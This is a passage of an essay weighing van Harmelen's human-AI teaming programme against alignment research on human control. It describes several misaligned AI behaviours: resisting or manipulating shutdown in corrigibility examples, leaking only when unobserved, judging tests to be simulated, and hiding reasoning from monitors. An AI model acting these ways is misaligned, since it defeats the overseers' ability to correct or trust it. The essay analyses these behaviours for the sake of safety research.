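The best known of the failed forecasts in van Harmelen's slides is by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten. Van Harmelen's later slides misquote the first sentence as "stop training as radiologists", which makes it advice to students rather than hospitals.

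Hinton's ten years ran out in 2026, and the advice looks bad. Deena Mousa's Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. It also reports that radiologists spend only a minority of their time interpreting images. So van Harmelen is right about the jobs, but Hinton's forecast was about who reads scans better, and we can't judge that from the number of radiologists. Even if AI read scans better, a hospital might keep hiring radiologists because demand for scans is growing, the law requires a doctor's signature, or they do much else besides.

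Software has also begun to read some scans on its own. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists still read the rest. This divides the labour, as van Harmelen recommends, but the radiologists' share shrinks each time the software can safely clear another kind of scan.

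Driving has moved further towards replacing humans. Elon Musk guessed in 2015 that full autonomy was about three years away, and in 2022 van Harmelen joked that Musk had been promising it within three years for the past ten. Since then, Waymo's service has grown to more than half a million rides a week with nobody at the wheel. According to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026), its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

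The same article reports that on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. These failures look a lot like the weakness van Harmelen describes, since the cars misjudged a situation that most drivers would have understood. Yet the cars kept carrying passengers on city streets without human drivers, so a machine can evidently have that weakness and still replace people in a large part of a job.

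The failed forecasts van Harmelen cites therefore show that the forecasters were wrong about dates. They are weaker evidence that AI won't replace humans, because a forecast can be years too early and still be right about the direction.

### Freelance work, chess and mathematics

The Remote Labor Index measures replacement more directly, by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

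The agents still fall short on more than half of the projects, which leaves plenty of work for people. The index measures how much of the work AI can do alone, but it doesn't test a freelancer and an agent working together. Such a team might do better or worse than either alone. The rise does suggest that any estimate of what people add to the team will quickly go out of date.

Chess is van Harmelen's favourite example of people and machines winning as a team. In the 2022 talk he called it a sad day when machines began to beat people, and a happy one when teams of people and machines began to beat the machines. Such teams did beat machines for a while. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) describes a 2005 online tournament in which they dominated even the strongest computers, and two amateurs with three computers won.

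Engines have become far stronger since, and a team would probably no longer beat the best of them playing alone. The inequality above suggests that a person who overrules a nearly perfect player is more likely to spoil a good move than to correct an error. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People may still contribute by choosing which lines to examine, but it rarely shows in the results. Van Harmelen's 2020 slides list this kind of chess as the state of the art in collaborative AI, but it is now a better example of a partnership in which the human contribution has become very small.

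In mathematics, the human share of the work can shrink within a single project. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. He guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a machine also did much of the checking.

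Claude did more here than it needed to earn the co-authorship van Harmelen had hoped for, and the human co-author's contribution is the one that needs explaining. His contribution may have been essential, since a good choice of approach can decide whether a proof succeeds. But with a single proof and nothing to compare it with, we can't tell whether Claude would have succeeded without him.

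## How his view compares with alignment research on human control

In 2025 van Harmelen remarked that collaborating with a computer requires some alignment with it. *Interview with Frank van Harmelen on the Future of Generative AI* (Fill, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) records a stricter version, that people can collaborate with an agent only if they have a "shared conceptual space" with it. He adds that collaborators constantly extend, clarify and debug this space. Alignment researchers usually also want shared goals, which are separate from shared concepts. For example, two lawyers on opposite sides of a case share nearly all their concepts but want opposite verdicts.

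### Generalising differently

Van Harmelen and Filip Ilievski, both at VU Amsterdam, led a paper on how people and machines generalise. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, according to the research group's news page. An earlier manuscript, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), takes its definition of alignment from a work co-written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Under this definition, alignment aims to "make AI systems act according to our preferences".

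To generalise is to apply what one has learned from examples to new cases. People often do this by forming concepts and causal rules from a few examples. Most current AI finds statistical patterns in many examples, and it can fail on cases unlike them. Ilievski and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns to tell oranges from avocados by colour alone. It would agree with a person about every ripe orange but get a green one wrong.

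They argue that for effective teamwork, the machine's answers only need to fit human concepts, even if the machine reaches them in a different way. But they add that when the partners disagree, as when the AI predicts one type of tumour and the doctor diagnoses another, the two need shared concepts and relations to find out where they diverged.

Alignment researchers have found that goals can go wrong in the same way as in the orange example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which looked the same as going for the coin during training. Matching outputs are therefore weaker evidence of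 a shared goal than of a shared category, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a confused one.

### The risks he names

When Ammodo asked van Harmelen about new risks in 2023, he named false information, bias and the lack of explanations. By 2026 he had added agents, AI systems that act in the world by sending emails, moving money or deleting files. He told Fill and colleagues that as a scientist he finds agents exciting, since a machine that acts can learn from the consequences, but that as a citizen he is scared. He thinks the current technology is "inherently unreliable" because its algorithms are probabilistic, and that it is irresponsible to let such agents take irreversible actions.

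All of these are ways a machine can get things wrong. Van Harmelen does not seem to have written directly about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, so the comparisons below are not his own.

His colleagues have come closer to the subject. In Hybrid Society's *Whose Values Shape AI?*, a 2025 episode without van Harmelen, the researcher Enrico Liscio retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a factory AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up the world's iron. Liscio concludes that a machine has to grasp people's values as well as their orders. Jonker is less worried for now. She says AI can't yet set its own goals the way people do, so in the end humans always tell it what to do, but she accepts that this might change.

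Jonker's point offers limited reassurance, because the factory AI doesn't set its own goals either. The harm came from how it pursued the goal its owner chose. An order to make paperclips also gives a capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't make paperclips while it is off.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. He and his colleagues formalise this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine has to learn them from what the person does. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that such a machine would ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off, because doing so serves its own objective.

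*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) isolates the last of these. Suppose a machine estimates that an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

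A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a perfect judge, so it gains nothing by asking. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does worse by asking. The last column of this table assumes that the person wrongly blocks a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, a tenth of the time.

| What the machine believes | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
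|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.6, −20 with probability 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

More generally, let *p* be the machine's confidence that the action is good and *e* the person's error rate. Deferring beats acting only if

20(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) > 10*pe*.

The left side is what the person saves by blocking bad actions, and the right side is what the person loses by blocking good ones. With an error rate of 10%, the machine does better to stop deferring once it is about 95% sure. So as the machine improves, its incentive to defer shrinks along with the team's advantage. One difference that matters a great deal for safety is that *p* is the machine's own estimate, so a machine that is wrongly 99% sure will go ahead just as readily as one that is rightly 99% sure.

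Van Harmelen's colleagues want something similar. In Hybrid Society, Liscio suggests giving AI more "self-doubt", so that it relies on people to check that it is doing the right thing. Báez Santamaría began her work on a chatbot that asks about gaps in its knowledge because, as she puts it in Hybrid Society, designers knew that their machines made mistakes, but the machines didn't. Her chatbot is mostly unsure about facts and opinions, though, whereas Russell's machine is unsure about its objective. For example, a robot can know every detail of a kitchen and still need to ask whether its owner would rather have dinner early or have it hot.

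People's preferences may also shift while the machine is learning them. Ilievski and colleagues observe that human intentions aren't always well formed or fixed, and that information from an AI can change them. They cite Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that common alignment methods can reward a system for influencing what its users want. In the off-switch example, a machine could raise its score by persuading the person to like the action. This is especially difficult for a hybrid team, because people are supposed to change their minds in conversation with the machine, and nobody has drawn a clear line between a good argument and manipulation.

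### Accepting correction when goals differ

An assistance game depends on the machine having roughly the right objective, which is to serve people whose wishes it doesn't fully know. In *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask what would keep people safe if the designers got the objective wrong. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its designers' attempts to correct it, even though its goals give it a reason to resist. Such a system tolerates shutdown and changes to its goals, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its designers to prevent either. It also repairs broken safety mechanisms, or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to correct any new systems it builds.

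This is hard to engineer. Suppose a machine expects to score 10 by finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down. It gains 10 by disabling the shutdown button. If the designers add a bonus of 10 for being shut down, the machine becomes indifferent to whether it is shut down. Suppose the button then breaks, and repairing it would lower the machine's score by 0.1. The machine leaves it broken, because it scores 10 whether or not the button works. If the designers raise the bonus to 12, the machine gains 2 by getting itself shut down, perhaps by frightening the operators. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

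None of the four CARE properties is the same as corrigibility, though responsibility is the closest. A responsible partner behaves well because it has the right norms, whereas corrigibility means accepting correction even when those norms are wrong. Van Harmelen has particular reason to want corrigibility, since he admitted in 2025 that shared norms had proved the hardest part of the programme to build. If his researchers can't yet give a machine a team's norms, they need some assurance about how it will behave without them.

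A perfectly corrigible machine, however, would help whoever controls it, including a hospital manager who wants to hide a surgical error. The AI partner van Harmelen proposes, which challenges people and respects the law, might refuse. Alignment researchers who prioritize corrigibility accept some of this risk because people can later correct bad orders given to an obedient machine, but may not get a second chance with a disobedient one.

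### Supervising more able systems

Deference and corrigibility both help only if the person's judgement is reasonably good. Ilievski and colleagues write that a human expert can easily catch a language model that makes up facts. An expert can often catch a wrong date easily, but is less likely to catch a subtle flaw in 50,000 lines of code, and can no longer easily catch errors once the system knows more than the expert does.

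Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that the supervisor couldn't do or easily check alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The people and the chatbot did better together than either did alone, so these teams met the standard of complementarity.

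Other researchers set AI systems against each other. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The result is encouraging, but the judges could have understood the story if they had been able to read it, whereas people might not understand a new theory in biochemistry even with the full text.

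The Hybrid Intelligence Centre has its own way of using AI to extend human judgement. In the podcast, Liscio describes a survey in which about 30,000 Dutch people explained which COVID-19 restrictions they would relax first. Their roughly 60,000 answers were far too many for researchers to read, so an AI system picked out a few hundred that differed in content, and people judged which values lay behind them. If a reader had just seen a comment about money, the system might look for one about loneliness. This method deals with the number of answers, each of which is easy to understand. It also gives the AI some control over what people see, so a selection error could hide a whole group's concerns from the readers who are meant to catch errors.

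People can accept a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean without reading every line, because a simple program checks each step. No such program exists for a treatment plan or an economic policy.

Current models are getting harder to supervise in at least one respect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over what their written reasoning shows. Other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. This also matters for van Harmelen's programme, because an AI that doesn't write out its reasoning is harder to collaborate with.

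### Mistakes and misbehaviour

Unreliability and deliberate misbehaviour call for different checks. Suppose an office assistant leaks confidential information in 1% of its emails, at random. A supervisor who reads 300 of them, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one leak (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the assistant leaks just as often but only when it can tell that nobody will read the email, the supervisor will find nothing, however many emails they read. Random checks still work if the assistant can't tell which emails will be read. Mythos 5's tendency to conclude, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated is a bad sign for any test that relies on a model behaving the same way whether or not it believes the situation is real.

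Van Harmelen's remedy for unreliability is to combine neural networks with explicit rules. His example for Fill and colleagues is a rule never to prescribe a certain drug to a pregnant woman. A real strength of his approach is that a rule outside the network blocks the prescription whether the network made a mistake or intended harm. But like the rule about competitors, this rule depends on the network to supply the facts. An unreliable network will sometimes leave the pregnancy out of the patient's record, and one that is trying to get the prescription through could do so every time.

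How much deliberate misbehaviour matters today is disputed. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It found the company's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

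On this account, the machine weaknesses that make people useful in the human-AI teams van Harmelen proposes also provide much of the present protection against misaligned AI. As AI improves, people would become less useful and the protection would weaken. Van Harmelen said in 2024 that machine intelligence will be different from human intelligence without exceeding it. If he is right, this worry applies less to his view, but alignment researchers are mostly preparing for AI that does exceed human intelligence.

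His focus on today's teams still has some merit, because a surgeon needs a usable microscope this year, and methods that work only for hypothetical superhuman systems won't help her. The two research programmes also agree on at least one practical rule, which is to keep an agent from taking irreversible actions on its own, whether it is careless or hostile.

### Other arguments against replacement

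Some alignment researchers oppose replacing humans with AI as firmly as van Harmelen does, for reasons that would also support his case. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI companies come to provide most of its revenue, that reason weakens, and citizens who can no longer strike have less bargaining power.

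This helps explain why replacing people might be "socially unattractive", which van Harmelen asserts without argument. It also suggests that good teams aren't enough. Suppose a hospital needs 100 scans read a day and employs five radiologists, who each read 20. If a good AI partner lets each radiologist read 50, the hospital needs only two, unless demand rises. Those two work in excellent hybrid teams, but the other three lose their jobs and whatever influence came with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about how much work and influence people keep overall, which van Harmelen's arguments about individual teams don't address.

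*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more drastic way to keep machines from taking over. It describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals and doesn't act. One part would generate theories to account for data and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty in both. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

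Van Harmelen would probably like the Scientist AI's explicit theories, which people could inspect. But it is nearly the opposite of a CARE partner. Bengio and colleagues want to make AI safer by removing its agency, whereas the Centre wants partners that negotiate, plan and take the initiative. Jonker complains in Hybrid Society that a current chatbot is like a hammer, because it never asks why you want to know something. Bengio's proposal leaves more of the initiative with people, but a machine that never acts is useless for some jobs, such as holding a surgeon's view steady.

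### Whether competition leaves room for partners

The writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only advises people will lose out to AI that acts. He reasons that a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive, so companies that remove this person will outcompete those that don't. He adds that agents can also become more intelligent, because they learn to choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. Branwen wrote about tools, but his objection applies to any partnership in which the machine has to wait for a person.

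Van Harmelen's own wishes show the appeal of handing tasks to AI. He told Fill and colleagues that he would like an assistant for online shopping. He would choose what to buy, and it would do the boring part, including filling in his details and transferring the money. Other people would also like to hand over the parts they find boring, and for a busy manager those may include most of the choices. The Remote Labor Index shows that clients can already hand over whole projects.

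He doesn't seem to have answered Branwen, but his position supplies a good reply, which is that competition rewards whatever the law makes profitable. Suppose an AI system processes orders, and a person who checks them for €4 an order catches one serious error in every 500. The check saves the company €2 an order if each error costs it €1,000, and €10 if each costs it €5,000, so the company keeps the check only in the second case. But if customers or bystanders bear the €5,000, the company drops the check anyway. Strict liability, one of the legal tools in the 2020 agenda, would make the company pay for these errors, so it would keep the check.

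This reply works best while people catch enough errors to justify their wages. Once they don't, liability gives employers a reason to prefer the autonomous machine, and only a direct requirement for human approval would keep people involved. Van Harmelen's objection to irreversible actions suggests requiring approval for those, but it isn't always clear which actions are irreversible. His shopping assistant transfers money, and a bank can't always recover a payment.

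A national rule of this kind also faces competition from abroad, because companies could move their work to a country without the rule, where Branwen's second reason would still give developers an incentive to build agents. Van Harmelen's comparison with medicine partly answers this. Drug companies also compete across borders, but a country can still refuse to let them sell a medicine that its own regulator hasn't approved. AI services are harder to stop at a border than pills, so such a rule would probably need agreement among several large markets.
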